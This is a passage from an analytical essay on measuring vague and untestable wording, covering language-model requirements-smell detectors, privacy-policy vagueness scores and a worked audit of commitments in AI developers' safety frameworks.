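| Model, no examples, reason first | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Model, pool of 20 examples, labels only | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Model, pool of 20 examples with reasons | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Model, pool of 320 examples, labels only | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 320 examples | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Without examples, the model missed about two of the 633 defects but flagged some 470 of the 633 harmless requirements. With twenty examples that included reasons, false alarms fell to about 290, but the model missed roughly 16 more defects. Larger pools of examples helped little. Reasons were more useful than extra labels, presumably because they showed the model what the testers cared about. BERT, an older and smaller language model, did worse even with 16 times as many examples.

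The researchers simulated the study's users by having a model draft reasons to fit the testers' labels, then checking and editing those reasons. Real testers might give less consistent reasons.

The even split between defects and harmless cases also inflates the precision figures. In Krisch's study, only 29% of weak words left real room for interpretation. At the same error rates, the model's precision on such text would be about 46%. If only 12% of the flagged words mattered, as Krisch and Houdek found, precision would fall to about 22%. Both figures are still clearly better than flagging everything, and they may be too low because the Mercedes-Benz benchmark deliberately includes many difficult cases.

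### Flagging nearly everything

Other studies found models much less able to tell unclear text from clear text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 short programming tasks. A model rewrote each clear task in four defective ways, one of which made it vague, and people checked about a quarter of the rewrites. The researchers then asked five models from 2023 and 2024 whether each text was ambiguous.

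Every defective text had a clear original, so flagging everything would again give 50% precision. Four of the five models had precision close to that, usually with recall above 75%. The fifth, CodeLlama, missed most of the defects. On one set of vague rewrites, Claude 3.5 had 99% recall and 51% precision, so it also flagged about 94% of the clear originals, and a user would learn almost nothing from its warnings.

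Some of the benchmark's labels are questionable. Orchid labels "return the product of the digits" as vague because the writer might have wanted only some of the digits. Most programmers would multiply all of them, so by Chantree's standard the sentence is probably innocuous. Labels like this can make a sensible detector appear to miss defects, but they don't explain why the models also flagged the clear originals.

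The models were also poor at finding the source of a problem. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade each answer by the furthest stage it reached: noticing an ambiguity, locating the ambiguous words, or offering plausible interpretations. Their localization figures are rarely above 23%, partly because they exclude answers that reached the last stage. With those answers included, Claude 3.5 located the vague wording in 70% of the vague texts in one subset and 35% in another, though it flagged nearly all the texts in both. Location matters in a safety framework because a paragraph may contain several commitments. Femmer and colleagues' definition of a requirements smell also requires a location.

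Specialized training can help a great deal. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a program that translates timing requirements for control systems into a formal logic. They trained separate detectors for vagueness and ambiguity. "Signal x₁ should decrease" is vague because it gives no amount, while "within the next 30 seconds" is ambiguous if the period could start at two different moments. For the vagueness detector, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model. For the ambiguity detector, they kept that model fixed and trained an additional network to separate ambiguous sentences from similar clear ones.

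| Detector | Accuracy on vagueness | Accuracy on ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 67% | 54% |
| Three computer science students | 79% | 72% |
| Trained detectors | 91% | 93% |

The prompted models did little better than chance on ambiguity, and the students beat them on both tasks. The trained detectors did about as well on defects that the researchers found in two existing datasets as on these test sentences, where GPT-4o had inserted the defects. This is evidence against the detectors having learned only patterns specific to GPT-4o. Timing requirements are still unusually easy to learn from, because the formal logic needs an interval, a threshold and a condition, and a detector can check whether a sentence has all three. Safety commitments have no comparable list of required parts, and nobody seems to have labelled thousands of them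 for training.

### Locating ambiguity by comparing readings

Fang and colleagues locate ambiguity in another way, closer to Chantree's panel. When their detector flags a sentence, a model translates it into logic several times, with some randomness. The program translates the results back into English and uses any differences between them to find the words that allow more than one reading. It then asks the user which reading is right. Human raters judged 94% of these questions effective.

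The same approach could work on a framework. A user could describe a borderline model, ask a language model many times whether the commitment allows the developer to deploy it, and see how often the answers differ. But models can disagree even when the text is clear. In one Orchid subset, programs that different models wrote for the same clear task behaved differently in 51% of pairs, and ambiguity raised this only to 57%. Comparing GPT-4's programs with one another gave a better signal. In another subset, their conflict rate rose from 14% for clear tasks to 28% for ambiguous ones.

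Agreement between runs is also weak evidence, since a model may default to the same reading each time. Models can work with poor wording. Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts* that smells only slightly reduced models' accuracy in judging whether code met a requirement.

### Do newer models discriminate better?

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested two much newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three reviewers had agreed on which requirements were defective and why. The published rates imply that the reviewers considered four of the 13 ambiguous.

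In a typical run, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all four ambiguous requirements but also flagged eight of the nine sound ones. Its precision was about 33%, compared with 31% for flagging all 13. Opus 5 caught three of the four and wrongly flagged four of the nine, for about 43% precision. Opus 5 was clearly more selective, but 13 requirements are too few to tell by how much.

An earlier benchmark by the same group, *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite problem, but it mostly tested defects other than ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found only 33% of the defects in the same 13 requirements and raised false alarms in 11% of the sound cases. These figures pool seven kinds of defect, and only four of the 30 defects were ambiguities. Nine were failures to reflect what the mission needed, which the models nearly always missed. A model can easily miss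 such failures and still raise too many alarms about wording.

On the same pooled measure, Opus 5 found 63% of the defects and wrongly flagged 26% of the sound cases. About half of each model's flags were correct, so the newer model found more defects mostly by flagging more. The group also found no steady improvement across ten OpenAI and Anthropic models released between 2024 and April 2026.

Overall, better instructions helped more than a newer model. *MARQ* turned the reviewers' reasoning into a checklist and added it to the prompt, which raised Opus 5's pooled precision from 50% to 76% and its recall from 63% to 83%. The same reviewers had also set the correct answers, which made the task easier. But the checklist did little to improve judgments of ambiguity. Opus 5 still wrongly flagged three of the nine unambiguous requirements, and GPT-5.6 Sol still flagged eight.

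Both studies left out verifiability, the quality closest to testability, because the reviewers lacked the information to judge it. Both also predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2. So it's unclear how well the best current models can recognize an untestable requirement, but the evidence so far gives little reason to accept their judgments without checking them.

### People working with models

Broccia and colleagues tested whether human reviewers correct for over-flagging, using 34 computer engineering students in Florence. Each student inspected two specifications of about 40 requirements, a week apart. Half used ChatGPT only in the first session and half only in the second. They had to find nine types of smell and decide which were nocuous.

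With ChatGPT, the students' detection scores (F1, which combines precision and recall) were about 8% lower on average. The 95% intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the true effect on detection could be considerably smaller. The students saved no time with ChatGPT and were no better or worse at judging which of the smells they found were harmful. Students who began without ChatGPT also improved more between sessions, by about 12% compared with 7%. The researchers suspect that some students relied on the model instead of reading closely.

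The participants were beginners who used models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and could prompt ChatGPT however they liked. Experts who use a model only to sort findings might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a new assessor to judge a framework better with a chatbot than by reading it carefully.

Asking a model to avoid smells doesn't remove the need for review. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini wrote requirements for two existing programs. Reviewers found smells in 38 (24.5%) of the 155 requirements that it was supposed to have written without them. Most of the smells were structural, such as putting several conditions in one requirement, and only three requirements contained subjective or unverifiable language. The study shows that a model's "smell-free" label is unreliable, but it isn't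 strong evidence that models write vague requirements.

When a second reviewer independently labelled the same requirements, agreement was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, not far above chance. Two of the researchers then wrote a codebook to settle the disagreements. It specified, for example, that "should" alone isn't a weak verb and that a pronoun is vague only if it could refer to more than one thing. If trained reviewers disagree this much about short software requirements, one person's labels are a poor standard for judging a detector, and one person's verdict on a safety commitment should be treated with similar caution.

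### A two-stage design

Unterbusch and Vogelsang combine a word list with a language model. The list finds candidate words, the model sorts them, and a person confirms or corrects each result. Because the list locates the words, the model only has to determine whether, for example, "appropriate" leaves a particular sentence unclear.

For a safety framework, the process could look like this:

```
split the framework into sentences
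for each word or phrase on a broad list of vague terms:
    collect the sentence, nearby text and relevant definitions
    have the model give a reason, then "likely defect" or "likely harmless"
assessors judge every likely defect
assessors also judge a random sample of the likely harmless findings
add the assessors' labels and reasons to the pool of examples
```

The list should be broad, with words such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently", because the model will never judge a word that the list misses.

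Filtering findings with a language model would only modestly reduce the review work for a single framework. The earlier projection for a 10,000-word policy gave about 70 vagueness findings, of which 8 to 27 were worth fixing. At the error rates that Unterbusch and Vogelsang measured with 20 examples, the model would leave 36 to 46 of the 70 to review and wrongly discard at most about one real problem. With so few findings, setting up the model would hardly be worth the trouble. Across the twelve frameworks that METR counted, though, it would reduce about 840 findings to between 430 and 550. It would help even more if someone were comparing every version of every framework.

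Nobody has measured those error rates on policy prose, so the random sample matters. If an assessor checks 20 findings that the model labeled harmless and none is a real problem, up to about 14% of the rest could still be real problems, at 95% confidence. If the assessor checks 60 and again finds none, that limit falls to about 5%.

Given the Florence experiment, assessors should probably record their own judgment before they see the model's reason. The reason is then most useful for finding a definition or footnote they overlooked. At least two people should judge each important finding, using a codebook agreed in advance. If they still disagree after reading the same definitions, they shouldn't simply average their answers or let the senior person decide, because their disagreement is direct evidence that the commitment is hard to test.

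## Tests on privacy policies and regulations

A safety framework is more like a privacy policy than a software specification. Engineers use a specification to decide what to build, while a company uses a framework or privacy policy to describe its own conduct to outsiders who had no part in the drafting. Researchers have tested several ways of finding and measuring vagueness in privacy policies, and a few have studied how people read ambiguous regulations. These studies are the closest so far to a test on safety frameworks.

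### Four kinds of vague term

*A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) sorts the vague terms in 15 privacy policies into four categories. The policies came from shops, telecoms companies and job sites. A companion paper by the same four researchers, *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016), lists the terms and reports how common each category was.

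| Category | What it leaves open | Examples | Share of vague terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal terms | Whether something happens | "may", "might", "could", "possibly" | 70.6% |
| Numeric quantifiers | How many, or which ones | "some", "certain", "most", "various" | 18.6% |
| Conditions | What triggers it | "as needed", "as appropriate", "depending" | 7.2% |
| Generalizations | How many exceptions there are | "generally", "typically", "usually" | 3.6% |

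The researchers stopped finding new terms after five policies, so the vocabulary of vagueness in this kind of document seems to be small.

Reidenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why a drafter writes "may". Sometimes the word summarizes several situations. The bookseller Barnes & Noble "may collect" personal information depending on how a customer deals with the company, and the drafter could have listed the dealings that lead to collection. In other cases, the company wants room for practices it hasn't started yet. An outsider can't tell from the wording which reason applies. Barnes & Noble also wrote that Microsoft "may share" information about people who log in with a Microsoft account. The drafter could easily have been exact here, because Microsoft's software shared a fixed set of details: name, email address, gender and age.

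### Scoring vagueness by paired comparison

If people rate sentences from 1 to 5, one person's 3 may be another's 4. Bhatia's group avoided this by showing people two statements at a time and asking which was clearer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning such choices into a ranking, then gives each kind of wording a coefficient b. The chance that someone finds wording i vaguer than wording j is

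P(i vaguer than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(bᵢ − bⱼ))

Equal coefficients give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. These are some of the published coefficients, with a sample wording for each combination of categories:

| Sample wording | Categories | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| "We share as necessary" | Condition | 1.78 |
| "We may share as necessary" | Modal, condition | 1.86 |
| "We may share" | Modal | 2.87 |
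| "We generally may share as necessary" | Modal, condition, generalization | 2.97 |
| "We generally share" | Generalization | 3.55 |
| "We generally may share" | Modal, generalization | 4.05 |

A word-list detector would report two findings in "We may share as necessary" and one in "We may share", so a simple count would make the longer sentence look worse. The survey coefficients, which differ by 1.00, imply that people would instead pick the shorter sentence as the vaguer one about 73% of the time. Reidenberg and colleagues think this is because "as necessary" suggests that sharing is exceptional. "Generally" has the opposite effect, and people would find "We generally may share" vaguer than "We may share" about 76% of the time.

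The added condition also makes the sentence slightly more testable. A company can't break "We may share", because sharing everything and sharing nothing are both consistent with it. The company could in principle break "We may share as necessary" by sharing unnecessarily, but an outsider would struggle to prove this because the sentence doesn't specify what the sharing must be necessary for.

In this model, only the difference between two coefficients has a direct meaning. Reidenberg's group calls statements like "We generally may share" twice as vague as ones like "We may share as necessary", presumably because 4.05 is about twice 1.86, but the difference means that people would find the first vaguer about 90% of the time. The paper also calls "as appropriate" several times vaguer than "as necessary", but the coefficients for single terms imply that people would find "as appropriate" vaguer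 in about two comparisons out of three. That is still a real difference, and safety frameworks use "appropriate" often.

To score a whole policy, the researchers add up the coefficients and divide by the number of statements about data:

V = (sum of coefficients) / (number of action–information pairs)

An action–information pair is one practice (collecting, retaining, sharing or using) applied to one type of information. A pair with no vague term scores zero but still counts in the average. Suppose a policy has four pairs, with one clear, one "may share", one "may share as necessary" and one "generally may share". Its score is (0 + 2.87 + 1.86 + 4.05) / 4, or about 2.2. If the company adds four more clear pairs, the score halves, even though the three vague pairs haven't changed. For this reason the researchers also score each practice separately. A safety framework would need separate scores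 too, since a developer could otherwise improve its average with easy promises to publish reports while leaving its deployment commitments unchanged.

The score also ignores what the company actually promises. "We sell all your data to anyone who asks" would score zero.

### Readers and regulators

Vague wording seems to make people trust companies somewhat less. Bhatia and colleagues gave people short scenarios that varied in vagueness and found that vaguer statements made people less willing to accept the privacy risk and to share their information. *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals* (Bhatia and Breaux, 2018) found that people perceived less risk when a statement included the condition and the purpose of a data practice.

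Reidenberg and colleagues used their score to ask whether regulation goes with clearer policies. They compared three groups. The first was five banks and other financial companies that used a model privacy form, which eight federal agencies had approved under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The form was optional, but using it guaranteed compliance with the law's notice requirement. Five other companies belonged to the US–EU Safe Harbor, an agreement that listed the topics a policy must cover without supplying any wording. Ten companies were in neither scheme. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores:

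| Group | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Model form | 0.53 | 0.35–0.96 |
| Safe Harbor | 1.20 | 0.79–2.07 |
| Neither | 1.47 | 1.02–2.09 |

(The accepted manuscript gives 1.36 for the last group, which appears to be the average for statements about collection only.)

The difference for the model form is large, and its range doesn't overlap with the range for companies in neither scheme. But the sample has only five such policies, and banks may have data practices that are easier to describe. The evidence on Safe Harbor is even weaker. Four of the five Safe Harbor members were job sites, while nine of the ten companies in neither scheme were shops or telecoms companies, so the small difference could easily come from the type of business.

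Even the policies based on the model form had vague passages. Bank of America and Capital One both scored 2.87 on data retention, the coefficient for "may" on its own. Citigroup and PNC didn't mention retention at all. The researchers recorded such omissions separately, so leaving out a topic did not raise a policy's vagueness score.

If the pattern holds more widely, providing approved wording improves clarity more than listing required topics. A rule that safety frameworks must discuss capability thresholds would be closer to Safe Harbor than to the model form, because it would set a topic without supplying the wording.

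### Automatic detection

*Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (Lebanoff and Liu, 2018) presents a dataset of about 4,500 sentences from 100 privacy policies. Each sentence contains at least one of 40 words suspected of being vague, and five crowd workers marked the vague terms in each. A word counted as vague if at least two workers marked it.

The researchers expected a word's vagueness to depend little on its context. To test this, they trained one detector on individual words alone and another on words in their sentences.

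| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 11% | 78% |
| Word in its sentence | 68% | 54% |

They concluded that their hypothesis was wrong. But the 11% makes word lists look worse than they are. The first detector learned from a list that included every word that was vague in even one sentence, about a quarter of all distinct words. A hand-picked list like Smella's is much more selective.

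Still, a detector needs context to avoid some false alarms. The "may" in "Users may post to our website" gives permission, so it isn't vague. A safety framework could contain a similar sentence, such as "Employees may report concerns to the board", and flagging it would mislabel a useful right as a vague commitment.

Nearly half of the words the context-aware detector missed were nouns. For example, in a promise to use "reasonable efforts", it caught "reasonable" but missed "efforts".

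The researchers also tried to sort whole sentences into four levels of vagueness, with poor results. Workers had rated 1,005 sentences vague or extremely vague, but the program put only 73 of them in either category and labeled most of the others "somewhat clear". Language models have improved a lot since 2018, but the human labels were also inconsistent. Three or more of the five workers gave the same score to only 47% of the sentences.

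*VASH* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPT-4o to judge which of two terms is broader. The program arranges about 7,450 terms in a hierarchy, from "information" at the top to terms like "full name" at the bottom. A term's score rises with the number of terms below it and falls with the number above it. Strictly, this measures generality rather than vagueness.

The program also detects "false vagueness", where a nearby phrase explains a general term, for example by listing the information it covers. Its F1 score for these cases was 0.82. Across 75,145 policies, Zhou and colleagues found about 100 vagueness-related terms per policy but only about eight instances of false vagueness, so drafters seldom explained these terms.

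A hierarchy like this could work well on Google DeepMind's "external parties", but it would do little for "sufficiently minimized", which needs a cut-off.

### Do readers of a regulation agree?

An engineer who has to comply with a regulation is in a similar position to an outsider assessing a framework, because neither wrote the text or can change it. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) gave 17 graduate students 50 minutes to find ambiguities in a 23-paragraph US rule that sets out what electronic health record software must do to be certified.

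The students used "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness and missing information. On average they found 33 instances in 104 lines. One paragraph requires software to let "certain users" adjust warnings about drug interactions, without identifying the users. Another requires that a user be able to "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" a patient's vital signs. It's unclear whether "electronically" applies to all three verbs, and "modify" presumably refers to the recorded values rather than the vital signs themselves.

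The students agreed moderately about how many ambiguities of each type there were, with an intraclass correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). But they hardly agreed about which paragraphs were free of ambiguity, with a kappa of 0.04. When they judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complied with each paragraph, kappa was 0.005, which is practically chance. Since they answered yes about 72% of the time, two students answering at random at that rate would agree on roughly 60% of paragraphs.

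That question is close to asking whether a commitment is testable, so the result is discouraging. But the students worked alone and quickly, with one short tutorial and no discussion. Assessors with a shared codebook should do better, as Femmer's researchers did after they discussed their false alarms.

Students were more likely to judge a paragraph unimplementable when they had noticed an unintended ambiguity in it (42%, or 74 of 178 answers) than when they hadn't (7%, or 9 of 121). But even readers who notice an ambiguity will often think the passage is clear enough to act on. Students also thought some ambiguities were deliberate. Thirteen thought so of a paragraph that gives authorized users access to records "during an emergency" without defining an emergency.

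Training seems to affect what people notice. Students who described themselves as technologists found 1.8 times as many incomplete statements as students more interested in business or law. The business and law group found 4.4 times as many words with several meanings as the technologists did. A panel assessing a safety framework should probably include both kinds of reader.

### Turning law into specific requirements

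People who build software to comply with regulations often complain about abstract wording. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge mentioned abstract wording. The paper's tool, TERE4AI, uses language models to try to reduce the problem. It splits the EU's AI Act into individual duties, reads a system's documentation and writes requirements for that system, each with a reference to the Act. GPT-6 Astra writes the requirements and Claude Opus 5.5 checks them.

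The tool generated 250 requirements for two open-source systems, one for ranking job applicants and one for analysing medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics rated 37 of them, and a majority judged nearly all of these correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. When Opus 5.5 rated the same 37, its ratings always matched the majority's on correctness and completeness, but less often on clarity and specificity.

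This result is much better than those of the earlier attempts to detect vagueness, but the task was different. The experts judged whether each requirement followed from the Act, and a requirement can follow from an open-ended duty without specifying how much the duty requires. The experts also disagreed about how the Act applied to the medical tool. Three of the five classed it as high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one couldn't tell.

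### What carries over to safety frameworks

An assessor of safety frameworks should look for modal verbs and conditions as carefully as for adjectives. In Lebanoff and Liu's sentences, workers marked "may" as vague 1,575 times and "appropriate" 25 times. The difference is probably smaller in safety frameworks, because they state many commitments with "will", but a search for vague adjectives alone would miss the thresholds that xAI says it "may utilize".

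The privacy taxonomy can just as easily miss vague terms, because it has no category for words like "sufficient", "meaningful" and "strong". Of the six framework phrases in the earlier table, its published list would catch only Amazon's "appropriate safeguards". Reidenberg and colleagues expected that other kinds of document would need new terms, and thought that reading a handful of documents would be enough to find them.

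Modal verbs and conditions also have different effects when the reader wants the action to happen. A cautious reader can treat "may share" in a privacy policy as "shares", but should read "may utilize" in a safety framework as "might never utilize". Likewise, "as necessary" narrows a permission to share data, but after "We will test our models" it narrows an obligation and lets the developer skip tests it considers unnecessary. The published coefficients therefore shouldn't be reused for frameworks. Repeating the survey would take fairly little work, since ten versions of a commitment make only 45 pairs.

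Christopher Bradley's *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies*, argues that consumers rarely read privacy policies and that the people who interpret them are mostly decision-makers inside the company. A policy therefore constrains the company only if it is clear enough to do so even when read in the company's favour. OpenAI's leadership likewise decides whether risks under its safety framework are "sufficiently minimized", so an assessor should ask what a commitment would still require on the reading most convenient for OpenAI.

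Other features of privacy policies don't carry over to safety frameworks. A company can usually find out what data it collects and who receives it, because its own software determines this, so a drafter can replace "may share" with the facts. But nobody can look up how far a safeguard must reduce the risk of a biological attack. Privacy policies also have experienced regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which takes action against companies that break their privacy promises. The model form gave Reidenberg and colleagues a benchmark for how much vagueness is acceptable. Safety frameworks don't yet seem to have an equivalent form, so an assessor can only compare one developer's wording with another's.

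## Vague words in current safety frameworks: a worked audit

Nobody appears to have published an audit of safety frameworks that uses requirements-smell methods. The closest thing is informal criticism. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch called OpenAI's standard for High capability "super vague" and complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Critics pick out the wording that seems worst, so their examples don't show how often a suspect word is harmless, which anyone relying on a word list also needs to know.

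The author carried out the small audit below by hand as an illustration. It covers 18 findings from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It measures only false alarms, because it starts from suspect words and so can't count untestable promises that contain none.

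### Procedure

1. Sort the sentences into commitments, goals, recommendations and descriptions. A capability threshold counts as part of a commitment if it decides when the commitment applies.
2. Flag every word on the lists for the four vagueness smells, and every word on a list of discretionary wording. Flag recommendations too, since a word-list detector would.
3. Look for a definition in the same sentence, the footnotes, the glossary and the other sections.
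4. Give each finding one of four verdicts: not a smell, not a commitment, defined, or untestable.

The lists are short stand-ins for the dictionaries in a tool like Smella. They combine words that earlier tools flag, such as "sufficient", "appropriate", "significant" and "may", with similar words that policy writers use, such as "credible", "competitive" and "feasible". "Untestable" means that the flagged word leaves an essential part of a commitment so unclear that even someone with the developer's internal records could not settle it.

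The author chose the passages to show different ways a finding can turn out, not at random, so the results can't be used to rank the three companies. One person made all the judgments, which is a weak standard, so the table gives the reasons for each.

| Flagged wording | Smell | Nearby definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no deployment until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Open-ended | Size of the harm only | Untestable |
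| OpenAI: outside evaluation "when available and feasible" | Loophole | None | Untestable |
| OpenAI: employees "may" request a summary of test results | Discretionary | Not needed | Not a smell |
| Google: the "appropriate governance function" decides on deployment | Open-ended | None | Untestable |
| Google: it must find the remaining risk "acceptable" | Open-ended | Factors, but no level | Untestable |
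| Google: "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | Open-ended | None | Untestable |
| Google: AI does researchers' work at "approximately comparable" cost | Ambiguous adjective | None | Untestable |
| Anthropic: developers should make a "strong argument" about misuse | Ambiguous adjective | Likely measures, but no standard | Not a commitment |
| Anthropic: users not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | Ambiguous adverb | None | Not a commitment |
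| Anthropic: a "strong argument" required if Anthropic is in the lead | Ambiguous adjective | Refers back to the recommendations | Untestable |
| Anthropic: AI replaces its researchers at "competitive costs" | Open-ended | Within a factor of 5 | Defined |
| Anthropic: a "small number" of specialists | Ambiguous adjective | Hundreds | Defined |
| Anthropic: safeguards "at least as robust" as an earlier system | Subjective | The system's name | Not a smell |
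| Anthropic: review by a "credible" party | Subjective | Criteria with more vague words | Untestable |
| Anthropic: review by a "disinterested" party | Subjective | No financial or close personal ties | Defined |
| Anthropic: outside review of "significantly redacted" reports | Ambiguous adverb | What a "reasonable" researcher would think | Untestable |
| Anthropic: full reports go to a "large number" of employees | Ambiguous adjective | At least 200 | Defined |
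| Anthropic: a reviewer "may not" have a financial interest | Discretionary | Not needed | Not a smell |

### Two precision figures

Fifteen of the 18 findings are real instances of vague or discretionary wording, a precision of 83%. Only nine of the 18 (50%) make a commitment untestable. The 83% is close to Smella's 82% on the four vagueness smells only by coincidence, since a different choice of passages would have given a different figure.

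Six findings account for the gap between the two figures. In four, Anthropic defines the vague word well enough elsewhere. The other two are in a recommendation, so there is no promise to test. A word-list detector can't recognize either situation.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. A more lenient assessor might accept "credible" and Google's two "appropriate" bodies, because an outsider could at least check whether a review took place. That would lower the second figure to 33%. A stricter assessor might reject "hundreds" as a definition, which would raise it to 56%. Neither change affects the first figure, because all four words are clearly vague. Assessors can therefore agree fairly easily on which words are vague and still disagree about which ones matter.

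### Uses that aren't vague

Two of the false alarms come from "may". OpenAI writes that employees "may also request and receive" a summary of test results, subject to certain limits. Here "may" gives employees a right, as it does for users in the privacy-policy sentence about posting to a website. Anthropic writes that a reviewing organization "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic". This is a prohibition and one of the strictest rules in Anthropic's policy, but a simple word list would flag it as optional.

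OpenAI also uses "may" to grant discretion, as when its Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives. A rule that matched "may not" would at least identify the prohibition.

The third false alarm is "robust". Anthropic promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The guards are programs that screen requests and responses for dangerous content, and Constitutional Classifiers are an earlier version. "Robust" is vague on its own, but here the earlier system provides a definite cut-off, as the doorframe does in "at least as tall as this doorframe". An assessor could run the same attacks against both systems and compare the results. The outcome could still depend on which attacks the assessor chose, because a new system might resist some kinds better and others worse.

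### Definitions that settle the question

Anthropic and Google both set a threshold for AI that can automate their own research. Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Google's version requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" but gives no figure. A model that could do the work for three times what the researchers cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition, but two assessors could disagree about whether it met Google's.

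(Read literally, "within a factor of 5" might exclude a model that cost a tenth as much as the researchers. Nobody is likely to read it that way, so the ambiguity is innocuous in Chantree's sense.)

The definition of "competitive" is in the same sentence, so even a simple rule could find it. Other definitions are further away. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons applies when a model lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a "small number" of world-leading specialists. Four footnotes narrow this down:

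- "Small number" means, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs.
- The weapons must be capable of causing consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

A detector that checks only the main sentence would flag "small" and probably "well-resourced", and miss the footnotes where Anthropic explains both. Extracting text from a PDF can also separate footnotes from the words they explain. For example, the notes to this row of Anthropic's table can come out in reverse order, with the note on "small number" first. An auditor who uses a program should therefore check that it has kept each footnote with its sentence.

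"Large number" is a harder case for a program. In the section on external review, Anthropic writes that a "large number of employees" will see unredacted risk reports and could object if the public version leaves out too much. The minimum of 200 employees appears in a separate section on governance. Anthropic added this minimum in version 3.4, when it stopped giving the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. The figure makes "large" testable, but the new promise is narrower than the one it replaced.

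Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers also give "disinterested" specific criteria. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, and the policy specifies family and romantic relationships and shared living arrangements. An outsider with the relevant records could check these criteria, although they don't cover every possible source of bias.

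### Definitions that add more vague words

A definition doesn't always help. The same rules come closest to defining "credible" when they require reviewers to have "significant experience and expertise" and incentives that make them "likely to be candid", but "significant" and "likely" are also vague. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This doesn't cover more realistic cases, such as a testing company that gets 70% of its revenue from AI developers. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether that company is likely to be candid.

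The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve the company's choice of reviewer. It is easy to check whether the trust approved, but approval shows only that the trust was satisfied with the reviewer.

Anthropic must complete an outside review when a report covers models past its threshold for automated research and is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they omit what "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", so that a reader couldn't "meaningfully" assess Anthropic's conclusions. This definition relies on three other vague words, "reasonable", "important" and "meaningfully".

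Anthropic then names four possible judges: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer who implements the policy, the board and the trust. The commitment can be tested only after one of them decides that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic must then get the report reviewed, and someone with the records could check that it did. If all four consider the redactions minor, an outsider who disagrees has to argue about what a reasonable researcher would think.

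Google deems its safeguards "adequate" if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". It lists factors to consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how often related incidents have happened. According to the glossary, the tracked and critical capability levels determine what is acceptable. But those levels describe what a model can do, so a reader who knows them still doesn't know how much risk Google will accept.

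Google automatically deems a model's risk acceptable if the model hasn't reached any of the capability levels. This is the only case with a definite answer. For more dangerous models, Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

A detector that cleared every defined word would wrongly clear all three of these. A simple precaution is to apply the word list to the definition too, then to the definitions of any words it flags, until this leads to something an assessor can check, such as a number, a name or an event, or the definitions turn out to be circular.

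### Recommendations that look like promises

The phrase "strong argument" in Anthropic's policy shows why the sorting step is necessary. It appears seven times, including once in the plural, and four of these uses are in recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic writes that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm through misuse. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

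The policy lists its recommendations in a table, with Anthropic's own plans in the next column. A program that extracts the text may merge the columns and mix the recommendations with the plans. The verbs help distinguish them somewhat, since the recommendations use "should" and the plans mostly use "will". But "will" does not reliably identify commitments. "We will strive" introduces a goal, while OpenAI states its main commitment in the present tense, with "We do not deploy".

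The plans column also contains statements that are neither promises nor recommendations. Anthropic expects to "continuously meet" the industry standard for this kind of weapon, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Its risk reports must discuss, where relevant, whether Anthropic believes it is meeting the recommended standards. An outsider can check whether a report includes this discussion, even though the standards are vague.

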